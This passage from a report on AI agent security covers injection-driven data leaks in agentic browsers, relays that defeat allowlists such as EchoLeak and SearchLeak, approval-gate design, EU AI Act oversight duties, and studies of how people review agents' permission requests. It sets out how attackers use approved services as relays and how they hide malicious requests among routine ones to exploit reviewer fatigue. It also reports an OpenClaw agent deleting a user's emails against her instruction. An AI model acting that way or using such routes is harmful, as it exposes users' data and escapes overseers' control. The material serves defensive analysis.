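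Brave, Google and Microsoft sent replies that the researchers called thoughtful. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack, and Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper appeared. A later University of Washington news article says that Perplexity also declined the report and that Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports similar flaws but names no products, because the affected vendors declined to coordinate on disclosure. It mainly recommends that developers extend the same-origin policy to agents.

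OpenAI's objection had some merit, because the researchers' basic injection test had the user ask the agent to do what the page said, but later evidence answers it. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of agents in five browsers, using imitation websites. The agents handled private information on one site and then visited another that contained an injection. In Atlas, the agent wrote the private information into the second site in 99 of 150 runs across all the site pairings tested.

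Wang and colleagues also found leaks without an attacker. In BrowserOS, an open-source browser, they asked the agent to summarise a page and enter the summary in a text box on that page. The page contained an embedded page from another site, and the agent copied that site's data into the box every time. The task made a leak likely, because the user asked for a summary of everything on the page. When the agent visited the two sites one after the other, with no injection, they saw no leaks.

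Their repair, SOPGuard, labels data much as FIDES does, but by the site it came from. If the agent tries to enter labelled data on a different site, the browser stops and asks the user. Violations in BrowserOS fell to zero, the agent completed about as many tasks as before, and running time rose by 2% to 6%. Transfers that the user approves do not count as violations, so this result shows that SOPGuard catches transfers between sites, but not whether users would make good decisions about them.

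### Which flaws a patch removes

Some of these failures were ordinary errors, such as a check in the wrong place or a connection left open. A developer can fix these errors and get the intended limit, so they aren't evidence against the idea behind it.

More fundamentally, a list of domains limits where an agent can send data, while the designer wants to limit who receives it. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak did not prevent SearchLeak, because a different approved service could also fetch outside addresses. Carefully reviewing every service on the list would help, but the review can go out of date. Anthropic notes that a remotely hosted tool may change its behaviour at any time after a user approves it.

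Designers can narrow allowlist entries. Cowork's fix in effect replaced "this domain" with "this domain, for this session", and a rule could also name the one function the agent needs. The flaw therefore lies more in coarse allowlists, including those users write for themselves, than in allowlisting itself. But even an exact entry does not control which data the agent sends. An agent allowed to post to a page that all staff can read can also post someone's salary there. Preventing that requires checking who may see the data, as FIDES does.

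| Failure | What the repair removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Uploads to other people's accounts through Anthropic's API | Misuse of functions at other approved domains |
| EchoLeak and SearchLeak | The reported routes out of Copilot | Another approved service that forwards data |
| Anthropic's security tests | The unnoticed internet connection | An escape through a flaw in the isolation software |
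| Claude Code at start-up | Code that runs before the user agrees | A user who agrees to trust a malicious folder |
| Agentic browsers, with SOPGuard | Transfers between sites without the user's knowledge | A user who approves a harmful transfer |

### Measuring what a leaky limit prevents

An incomplete restriction may still stop most attacks. In EchoLeak, for example, Microsoft's list blocked the direct route, so the researchers had to find an approved service to act as a relay. Cowork's list likewise stops attackers who simply tell the agent to send files to their own server. OpenAI says Lockdown Mode reduces data theft but does not rule it out.

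Attackers share what they learn, which weakens this reply. Once somebody finds a relay, it works against every user of the product, so a list that blocks 99 routes out of 100 does not necessarily prevent 99% of thefts. But a vendor that runs the service can close the route for everyone at once, as Microsoft did both times.

It is hard to judge from published cases how much protection these restrictions still provide, because researchers write about the restrictions they defeat, and attacks that a restriction blocks seldom become public. Thefts through approved services are also hard to count because, according to Anthropic, the logs show only a successful, authorised request. Isolation can make the problem worse, as companies that tried Cowork found when their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic's current remedy is to export event logs afterwards,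 which does not give these companies live monitoring.

A controlled comparison would be more informative. Testers would give the same agent the same tasks and attacks, with the restriction switched on and then off. If attacks succeed at rate $p_0$ without the restriction and $p_1$ with it, the share of successful attacks it removes is

$$1 - \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

If the attack success rate fell from 40% to 2%, for example, the restriction would have cut successful attacks by 95%. Wang and colleagues made this kind of comparison by testing BrowserOS with and without SOPGuard.

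Test results for a list of approved destinations depend heavily on the attackers. Attacks written for an unrestricted agent will mostly send data straight to an unapproved address, and almost any list will stop them. In a fair test, attackers would see the list and have time to search the approved services for a relay. Testers should record how long skilled attackers need to find one, since a longer delay makes the limit more useful. They should also record how many legitimate tasks the restriction prevents and how long a known route stays open. In EchoLeak's case, that was about four months from the first report to the full fix.

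Companies could look for leaks in working systems by planting fake records with unique markers and watching for them elsewhere. A marked file that turned up in a stranger's account would reveal a leak that the traffic logs had recorded as normal. Anthropic used a marker in a related way after the February 2026 phishing exercise. Staff had shared the malicious prompt on Slack, the company's messaging service, before someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. They then added a unique string to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

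## When an agent must stop and ask a person

Several of the restrictions above ask the user to decide. SOPGuard asks the user before an agent moves labelled data from one site to another, and ChatGPT can warn the user before it opens an unfamiliar address. In both cases, a program has detected something that may be harmful but may also be what the user wants, and a person must decide which.

### Escalation and similar arrangements

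Under escalation, nothing happens until the person answers. If an agent has escalated a payment and the user is asleep, no money moves.

An agent that only notifies the user of an action does not wait for a response. Parker explains that Chrome's agent keeps a work log where the user can follow each step, and that the user can pause the task or take over at any time. This helps a user who is watching, but the agent carries on if the user is away. Reviewing actions afterward works well for a document with saved versions, because the reviewer can restore the old text, but a reviewer who finds a mistaken bank transfer may not be able to get the money back.

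Under an escalation policy, the model doing the task does not choose whether to stop and ask a person. Clarifying questions are the most similar to escalation, because the agent also stops and waits for a reply, but the model chooses whether to ask them. It is unlikely to ask if it is confidently wrong or is following planted instructions.

### Four ways to involve a person

The simplest request is to confirm a single action, such as sending one email. The person can check the final recipient and text. But an agent that renames 200 files might ask 200 times.

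Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one, but outside text can still change what goes into each step, as with the schedule sent to John Doe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a plan that contains only commands to find and move files. An injection could still use those commands to copy sensitive files to a public network drive. A cautious designer would have the user approve the plan and then confirm any sensitive step whose details came from outside.

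An agent can also hand the step over to the user. In Parker's example, Chrome's agent puts a T-shirt in a shopping basket, stops at the payment page and shows a "Take over task" button. The user then pays on the shop's own page, where they can see the price, but they still have to notice if the agent chose the wrong shirt.

These forms all assume that the user can judge the action. If the user cannot, the agent should refer the case to an expert, as the diagnosis chatbot described earlier consults a doctor.

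### Which actions are sensitive

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, recommends a pause before cancellations, edits, shell commands and sensitive actions in connected services. Five considerations can put an action on such a list:

| Consideration | Example | Why a person should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Permanently deleting email | Nobody can repair a mistake afterwards |
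| Money | Completing a purchase | The recipient may not return it |
| Private data | Opening a site with medical records | The data enters the agent's context, where planted text can make use of it |
| Effects on others | Sending a calendar invitation | Other people act on it |
| Access to new systems | Contacting a server that is not on the allowlist | It widens what later steps can reach |

NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) gives an example of the last kind. NVIDIA's NemoClaw software intercepts an agent's request to contact an unlisted server, and the person who runs the agent decides whether to allow it.

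Asking also has a cost. Let $p$ be the probability that a proposed action is wrong, $q$ the probability that the reviewer notices, $L$ the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and $c$ the cost of the interruption. A request is worth making if

$$p\,q\,L > c.$$

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong, a human reviewer notices half of the wrong ones, and a wrong payment loses $500. Each request for approval saves 25 cents on average, which hardly justifies interrupting anyone. If a wrong payment would lose $50,000, each request saves $25. A company could therefore require approval only for payments above a set amount. But an attacker who guesses that amount can stay below it, so the rule should also count the total the agent has paid.

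If nobody should approve an action, the system should block it instead of asking a reviewer, who might carelessly say yes. For agents that carry out authorised security tests, OpenAI recommends denying credential theft, data exfiltration and destructive changes outright, and pausing only for ambiguous or high-risk actions.

### Fixed lists and triggers that a model judges

Chrome combines the two approaches. In the design that Parker described in December 2025, the browser involves the user at these points:

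- Before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or personal medical information. Code checks the site against a fixed list.
- Before Chrome signs in to a site with Google Password Manager. The model has no direct access to the stored passwords.
- Before a purchase, a payment, a message or another consequential action. Here Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause", and then either ask permission or have the user complete the step.

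The promise is weaker for purchases and messages because recognising them takes judgement. The button that completes a purchase might read "Buy now", "Continue" or "Start free trial", and no list covers every wording. A model can recognise a button it has never seen, but it can also miss one. Parker compares this check to Chrome's other safety classifiers, whose handling of edge cases Google is still improving.

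The site list gives the same result every time, whatever a page contains. But the agent can open a small clinic's website without asking if nobody has added it to the list. It may also make a user confirm a visit to a bank's website just to look up opening hours. The password check is hard to evade because the sign-in has to go through the password manager, but it does nothing on sites where the user is already signed in.

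A developer can also make approval depend on the details of a tool call. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that a tool can require approval every time or only when a function that checks the call's arguments returns "true". In one example, the agent needs approval to send an email only if the subject line contains the word "spam". A shop could likewise require approval only for refunds above $100.

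A list of dangerous actions won't stop any that its author forgot. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, has a setting that lists allowed commands instead. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, these commands run freely and every other command needs approval, so leaving out a safe command causes only an unnecessary question. Entries can still be too broad. Permission to run the programming language Python, for example, could cover any program written in it, so a stricter setting requires approval whenever a command includes the program's code directly.

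### An email to a colleague

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against exempting an assistant's emails within the user's own company from safeguards. A policy designed to stop data theft would allow these emails because nothing leaves the company, but a prompt injection could make the assistant ask a coworker to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. The coworker has good reason to trust a message from the user's account. If the coworker also reviews requests from other agents, the email could lead them to approve something much more harmful.

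The email counts as sensitive because it affects another person and the user cannot take it back once the colleague has read it, even though it costs no money, exposes no private data to outsiders and opens no new system.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think reviewing such emails is little trouble on a desktop computer, where the user has just asked for the message and expects to see it. Reviewing them is considerably harder through a voice interface. A narrower rule could exempt messages whose recipient and content came from the user, as in "tell Priya I'm running late", and require approval for messages the agent wrote after reading outside material. The program would then have to track where text came from, as FIDES does.

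### An approval gate step by step

Suppose a shop uses OpenAI's toolkit to build a customer-support agent that can cancel orders. Approval works as follows:

1. A developer marks the cancellation tool as needing approval.
2. A customer asks the agent to cancel order 123, and the model requests the tool call.
3. The toolkit checks the rule before running the tool. Since nobody has made a decision yet, it records a pending request and does not run the tool.
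4. The run pauses. The toolkit gives the shop's application the pending request and a saved copy of the run's state.
5. The application shows the tool's name and arguments to a member of staff, who approves or rejects the call.
6. The application resumes the same run from the saved state. If the person approved the call, the tool runs. If not, the model receives a message that the call was rejected and continues without it.

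The person's decision goes to the toolkit and applies to one tool call, so the model does not have to work out whether a new message in the conversation amounts to permission.

The gate also covers any agents that the main agent calls, and a request for approval from one of them pauses the whole run. The toolkit's general checks on incoming text run only for the first agent in a chain, so OpenAI advises developers to put checks next to the tool that carries out the action.

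A reviewer can weaken the approval requirement by approving a tool for the rest of the run. If they do this after checking one harmless email, they also approve the next one, whoever receives it. Developers can weaken the requirement further by letting code answer the requests. A short sample program in OpenAI's guide approves every request automatically. The toolkit pauses the action until it receives a decision, but the developer has to make sure that a person makes that decision.

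### When the request to ask first is only text

A user can instead write "ask before acting" in the prompt. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, relied on an instruction like this in February 2026. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue told OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

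The instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was large enough to fill the model's context, so the program shortened the history, a step called compaction. By Yue's account, the shortened history no longer contained the instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and shut down its processes.

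Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, and Krebs on Security (2026) give the same outline, but all the reports depend on Yue's own posts, and they differ on the damage. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, and a conference speaker whom Ahmed quotes said it deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The cause is also not completely certain. Yue had tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something.

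No report suggests that an attacker was involved. The instruction failed because it was part of the model's context, which compaction can shorten. An approval gate's rule is part of the program that runs the tools, so compaction cannot remove it. This difference matters most in long tasks, which are more likely to fill the context.

Afterwards, the agent saved a rule to its memory requiring it to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. This may make a repeat less likely, but the rule is still text that the model has to read and follow.

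OpenClaw can now block commands on the user's computer until a person approves them. But by default, it lets these commands run without approval when one trusted person operates the agent, which its developers say is intentional. The approvals cover only commands, so they might not stop an email tool that deletes messages without running a command.

Restricting the agent's access would have suited Yue's task better than either kind of asking. She wanted only suggestions, which an agent can make with read-only access. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* describes read-only sessions in which the agent has no tools for editing or writing files. A mailbox connection without a delete function would apply the same principle.

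### What the reviewer needs to see

If the agent's model writes the description on an approval screen, a prompt injection can make a harmful action sound routine. Ordinary code, not the model, should therefore display the tool and its exact arguments, as a sample program from OpenAI does. For security-testing agents, OpenAI recommends giving the reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to evaluate it.

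The screen where a person approves the agent's actions also has to be outside an attacker's control. Krebs on Security quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, who found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels that their owners had left open to the internet. He warned that an attacker who takes over a panel can filter out messages and alter responses before the user sees them. An approval request on that panel could then show one recipient while the agent writes to another.

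Nobody should be able to change the action after the reviewer has approved it. OpenClaw stores the exact command, folder and session with each request, and refuses to run the command if any of them changes. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to tie the approval to the script file, so an attacker cannot replace the code while the request is pending. It refuses to run the command if it cannot identify exactly one file to check. Its developers do not claim complete coverage, because a program can load further code in ways the check does not follow.

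Even an exact description of an action can mislead the person asked to approve it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that many commands mean little to people without computer expertise, and that an attacker can hide private data in an email using invisible characters. Trusted code can remove those characters or make them visible. Delayed effects are harder to display. For example, a hijacked coding agent might insert a reference to a malicious package into a program, and the developer might install the package later, when the program fails to run.

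Reviewers also need to know where the values came from. In the earlier refund dispute, a request to pay the buyer's inflated figure could look normal. A careful reviewer would probably stop it if the screen also showed that the figure came from the buyer's claim and exceeded the amount in the order record. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that tracking like CaMeL's could make human checks more effective. But they warn that people ignore extra information when reading it becomes tedious, so a designer might show sources only for the most important values, such as the amount and the recipient.

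### When nobody answers

An agent may need approval when no reviewer is available. For security-testing agents, OpenAI recommends that the system "fail closed", which means that the action does not go ahead if the review times out or the reviewer is unavailable. OpenClaw also blocks commands that need approval by default if it cannot reach an approval screen. Users can change this setting so that the command runs anyway, but they then lose the protection whenever nobody is available.

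An agent can wait for approval of an action without ending the task. OpenAI's toolkit can store a paused run and resume it later, and approved calls can proceed while others wait. In an example from Cloudflare, a program that handles expense claims waits up to seven days for approval. If the time runs out, the program should notify the agent that the action did not happen. Otherwise, the agent may continue as if the claim had been paid.

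If an approval comes late, the facts may have changed. For example, a colleague might have already paid the invoice. Checking that the command is unchanged would not catch this, so the program should also check that the invoice is still unpaid before paying it. The agent's code may also have changed, and OpenAI suggests storing a version number with the paused run so that the right version resumes it.

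Waiting for a person to answer can itself cause harm. Suppose an agent that monitors a company's servers asks permission to shut down one that is leaking customer records. The company could send the request to a second person if the first doesn't answer within a few minutes, and let the agent block that server's outgoing traffic in the meantime.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that depends largely on what a system is for. An assistant that tidies an inbox would not normally fall into it, but one that ranks job applicants usually would. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

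- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The article does not generally require a person to approve each action. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a company might satisfy it with monitoring and a reliable stop button in some uses but need an approval gate in others. The stop requirement is separate from approval. Yue's agent acted without permission, and she also could not stop it from her phone.

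The rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, is closer to an approval gate. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

According to a recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, oversight measures should where appropriate include built-in constraints that the system cannot override. Unlike a gate, an instruction in a prompt would hardly qualify, because the model can fail to follow it. The recital also calls for overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

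None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and biometric identification. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The EU had planned for all of the Act's rules to apply by August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, attributes the difficulties with the original rules partly to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national systems for checking compliance.

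## How well people review agents' requests

An approval gate protects the user only if the reviewer notices when something is wrong. The payment example above assumed that a reviewer would notice half of the wrong payments. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, people noticed about one dangerous request in seven.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and answered permission prompts as they went. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no harm.

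Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and the rest approved it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode, which reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

With so many testers, chance could shift the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. It is less certain that real users would do as badly. The testers did not own the code and had nothing they cared about at stake, so a developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, and a developer who has used an agent for months may have a stronger habit of clicking "approve". The testers' experience is also unclear,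 because Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, while the chart caption that Willison quotes calls them paid developers. Even if people protecting their own code rejected three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve about 59% of them.

Anthropic published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most subscribers, so it also had an interest in showing that people review badly. It decided for itself which commands were clearly dangerous, and it does not report how often the testers refused harmless ones. None of this makes the count of 143 wrong, but a repeat by an outside group, with developers working on their own projects, would be much stronger evidence.

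The decline over a session is less certain than the overall figure. It is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not report how many testers saw the command late in a session or whether the timing was random. The testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

### What approval rates leave out

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts in real work. An earlier Anthropic post gave the figure as 93%. Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so neither number is an error rate.

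Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $d$ the catch rate, meaning the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. The share of all requests refused is then

$$p\,d + (1-p)\,f.$$

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, which is more than Claude Code's users approve. Those users refuse about 30 requests in every 1,000, and at most one of the 30 is harmful. The number of refusals would be almost the same whether they caught every harmful request or none. Measuring $d$ requires knowing which requests were harmful, so Anthropic planted a harmful request.

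Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently give plans more thought than single commands. But people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, and Anthropic does not say how many of the rejected plans were dangerous. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), while 54% mentioned a wrong or overcomplicated approach and only 34% a risky or destructive command.

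Many users have also chosen settings that reduce the number of approval prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic adds that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow a whole programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules, so somewhere between a quarter and a half of users have in effect removed the check on shell commands. At some point, 62% have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off.

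Users can't catch a dangerous command if they are never asked to approve it. If harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, and users catch 13.6% of them when asked, the quarter of sessions without prompts lowers the overall catch rate to about 10%. Broad allow rules in the other sessions would lower it further.

These habits show up in reports of real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them per session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the action. People are more likely to report an agent that damaged something than one that worked properly, so these counts are weak evidence of how often review fails.

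### How people do in other studies

Researchers outside the AI companies have measured catch rates both lower and much higher than Anthropic's.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Most stopped the agent from posting publicly that they were travelling, but only four stopped it from calling the airport to confirm the flight. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might be glad of the call.

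In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a conventional prompt, reviewers refused 45% of the bad requests. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes an informal browser game in which players caught about two in three threats over some 40,000 plays.

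People did far worse in the study *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Its 303 participants did ordinary work, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with help from an agent that the researchers had compromised. With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual. Participants did not have to approve each action, so the study measures general attention more than the quality of approvals.

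The gap between these results probably has more to do with the setting than with the reviewers' ability. Yan's and Hossain's participants only had to review requests, and between a third and a half of those requests were bad. Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding task and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, and Li's participants were concentrating on their assignments. Nobody has varied these conditions within a single experiment, but everyday use of an agent looks more like the Anthropic and Li studies, because users are trying to get something else done and nearly every request they see is fine.

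Developers' own accounts are consistent with these findings. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is true, people guard against obviously serious actions better than their average attention suggests, although Anthropic's testers let most of those through too.

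Developers who review their agents' code carefully do not seem to be much more careful when approving their agents' actions. In Wu's survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Reviewing the code afterwards does not make up for approving actions without close review, because a command can delete files or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

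Some field evidence also suggests that reviewers relax with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared individual reviewers' early and late decisions on code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into comments. Approval of human-written submissions fell over the same period, and the typical submission stayed about the same size. Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this pattern better than justified trust alone. However, they measured approvals, not mistakes, so better code from the agents could account for part of the rise.

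Security researchers saw the same problem long before agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite work from 2010 to 2013 which found that few people read or understood Android permission screens, that people accepted consent dialogs that looked familiar, and that the design of browser warnings strongly affected whether they worked.

### When a request is worth its cost

The earlier rule for when an agent should ask can now use a measured catch rate, $d$. The agent should ask when $p\,d\,L > k$, where $p$ is the probability that the action is harmful, $L$ is the loss from a harmful action, and $k$ is the loss from the interruption.

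Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful action costs $5,000, and an interruption costs $0.50. At Anthropic's average catch rate of 13.6%, each request prevents $0.68 of expected loss, which is more than the interruption costs. At the 5% rate late in a session, it prevents only $0.25, so the request loses money. The break-even catch rate is the cost of an interruption divided by the expected loss per action, $k/(pL)$, which is 10% here.

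Fifty cents is a plausible cost per decision, equal to 30 seconds of a person's time at $60 an hour. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision, which would cost 13 cents at that rate. Hossain's took 16 to 39 seconds, depending on how much they had to read. These times don't include returning to the interrupted work.

Reviewers also refuse things they should have allowed. If each wrong refusal costs $W$, the net value of a request is

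$$p\,d\,L - k - (1-p)\,f\,W,$$

where $f$ now counts only mistaken refusals. In the invented case, a request at the 13.6% catch rate leaves a surplus of $0.18. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 2% of harmless actions and each refusal costs $10 in delay and rework, that takes away $0.20, and the request is no longer worth making.

The formula also assumes that refusing a request prevents the damage it would have done. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Users often want the agent to find an alternative, but the refusal doesn't help if the alternative does the same damage.

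When a harmful action would be very expensive, asking a person to review it can save more than the review costs and still leave most of the risk. Suppose the action would cost $500,000 and the expected loss is $500 per request. A reviewer who catches 5% of such actions saves $25 per request, leaving an expected loss of $475. An action like that needs a stronger control, such as blocking it or taking away the agent's access.

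### How extra requests can reduce protection

The calculation so far treats each request separately. But if attention declines with every prompt, each request also makes the reviewer worse at judging later ones.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a session. Ten are risky, each with a 1% chance of causing a $5,000 loss, and the other 90 are routine, each with a 0.01% chance of the same loss. Assume the user catches 17% of harmful requests among the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, and that the risky actions are spread evenly over the session.

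| | Ask about the 10 risky actions | Ask about all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss that requests cover | $500 | $545 |
| Average catch rate | 17% | 11% |
| Expected loss prevented | $85 | $60 |
| Cost of interruptions | $5 | $50 |

Asking about everything covers slightly more risk but prevents less loss, at ten times the cost. More generally, let $R$ be the expected loss from the risky actions and $r$ that from the routine ones. Asking about both protects more only if

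$$\frac{r}{R} > \frac{d_{\text{few}}}{d_{\text{all}}} - 1,$$

where $d_{\text{few}}$ and $d_{\text{all}}$ are the average catch rates with few requests and with all of them. With rates of 17% and 11%, the routine actions would need to carry more than half as much total risk as the risky ones. In the example, they carry 9% as much.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) reached the same conclusion with a simulation on 125 coding-agent actions. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a threshold number of requests, then gets steadily worse until it catches only one harmful action in five. When that threshold was 25 requests, 57% of the harmful actions got through if the reviewer was sent every action. That fell to 42% if the reviewer was sent only the 64% of actions selected by an automated risk score.

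An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious request among routine ones. In the simulation, a system that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer approved the malicious request 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A system that sent 26% resisted the attack until about 100 routine actions. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire in this way, so its results don't show how quickly real people tire. Turan's simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes at first, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the beginning.

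### Fewer requests

Users who write broad allow rules get fewer requests, but a rule that allows all Python programs removes the dangerous requests along with the routine ones. A designer can instead let the agent act without asking when it can do little damage, for example by confining it to a folder whose files are easy to restore. In Salerno's survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

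In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance blocked less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% for the other group. Because they had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Yan could not establish why they were more lenient. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone, in which case the experiment could not show the main benefit of asking less.

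Some products try to use past approvals to infer what a user wants. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a preference. A system that learned from a bored user's approvals would turn them into a permanent rule. Yan suggests a safer approach, in which the system could detect that the user always approves messages to one recipient, propose a rule for that recipient alone, and ask the user to confirm it.

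### Reviewing plans and checkpoints

Users give plans more thought than single commands, and rejecting a plan wastes little effort because the agent has not started the work. But a user cannot approve details that the agent has yet to discover, such as which files a search will find.

Checkpoints during the task fill part of this gap. If each step succeeds with probability 0.95, a 20-step task goes entirely right only 36% of the time, and a user who checks only at the end may have to review every step to find the first mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks to minimize the time spent checking plus the expected time spent finding errors and redoing work. In a test with 48 participants, this cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred it.

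Zhou's model assumes that users always recognise an error when they check, and that the agent can redo the work. Both assumptions are reasonable for editing an image, but not for making a payment.

### Clearer displays

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people decide better when they see more. In one of their cases, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is approved and the filename is ordinary, but the file contains the raw invoice rows that the user wanted to keep back. Each of four groups of 20 reviewers saw a different display:

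| Display | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last display explicitly stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers this information in any form. The further gain from stating the effect could be due to chance because the groups were small. It also disappeared for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers would also have to rely on the software that writes the statement, and the study did not test what happens when the statement is wrong.

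The better displays also made people refuse more harmless requests. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and causes a $5,000 loss, as assumed earlier, moving from the first display to the last would prevent another $1.54 of loss per request. The extra 17 seconds would cost $0.28 at $60 an hour. The change would be worthwhile as long as a wrong refusal costs less than about $22. This estimate uses catch rates from a study in which half the requests were harmful, so the real gain is probably smaller.

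Other evidence supports showing effects instead of commands. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. In Wu's survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve several kinds of sensitive action without much scrutiny. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should also show whether the user can undo the action and let the user rule out a whole approach as well as a single step. For example, a user who refuses access to a password file may also want to forbid any other action that needs the password.

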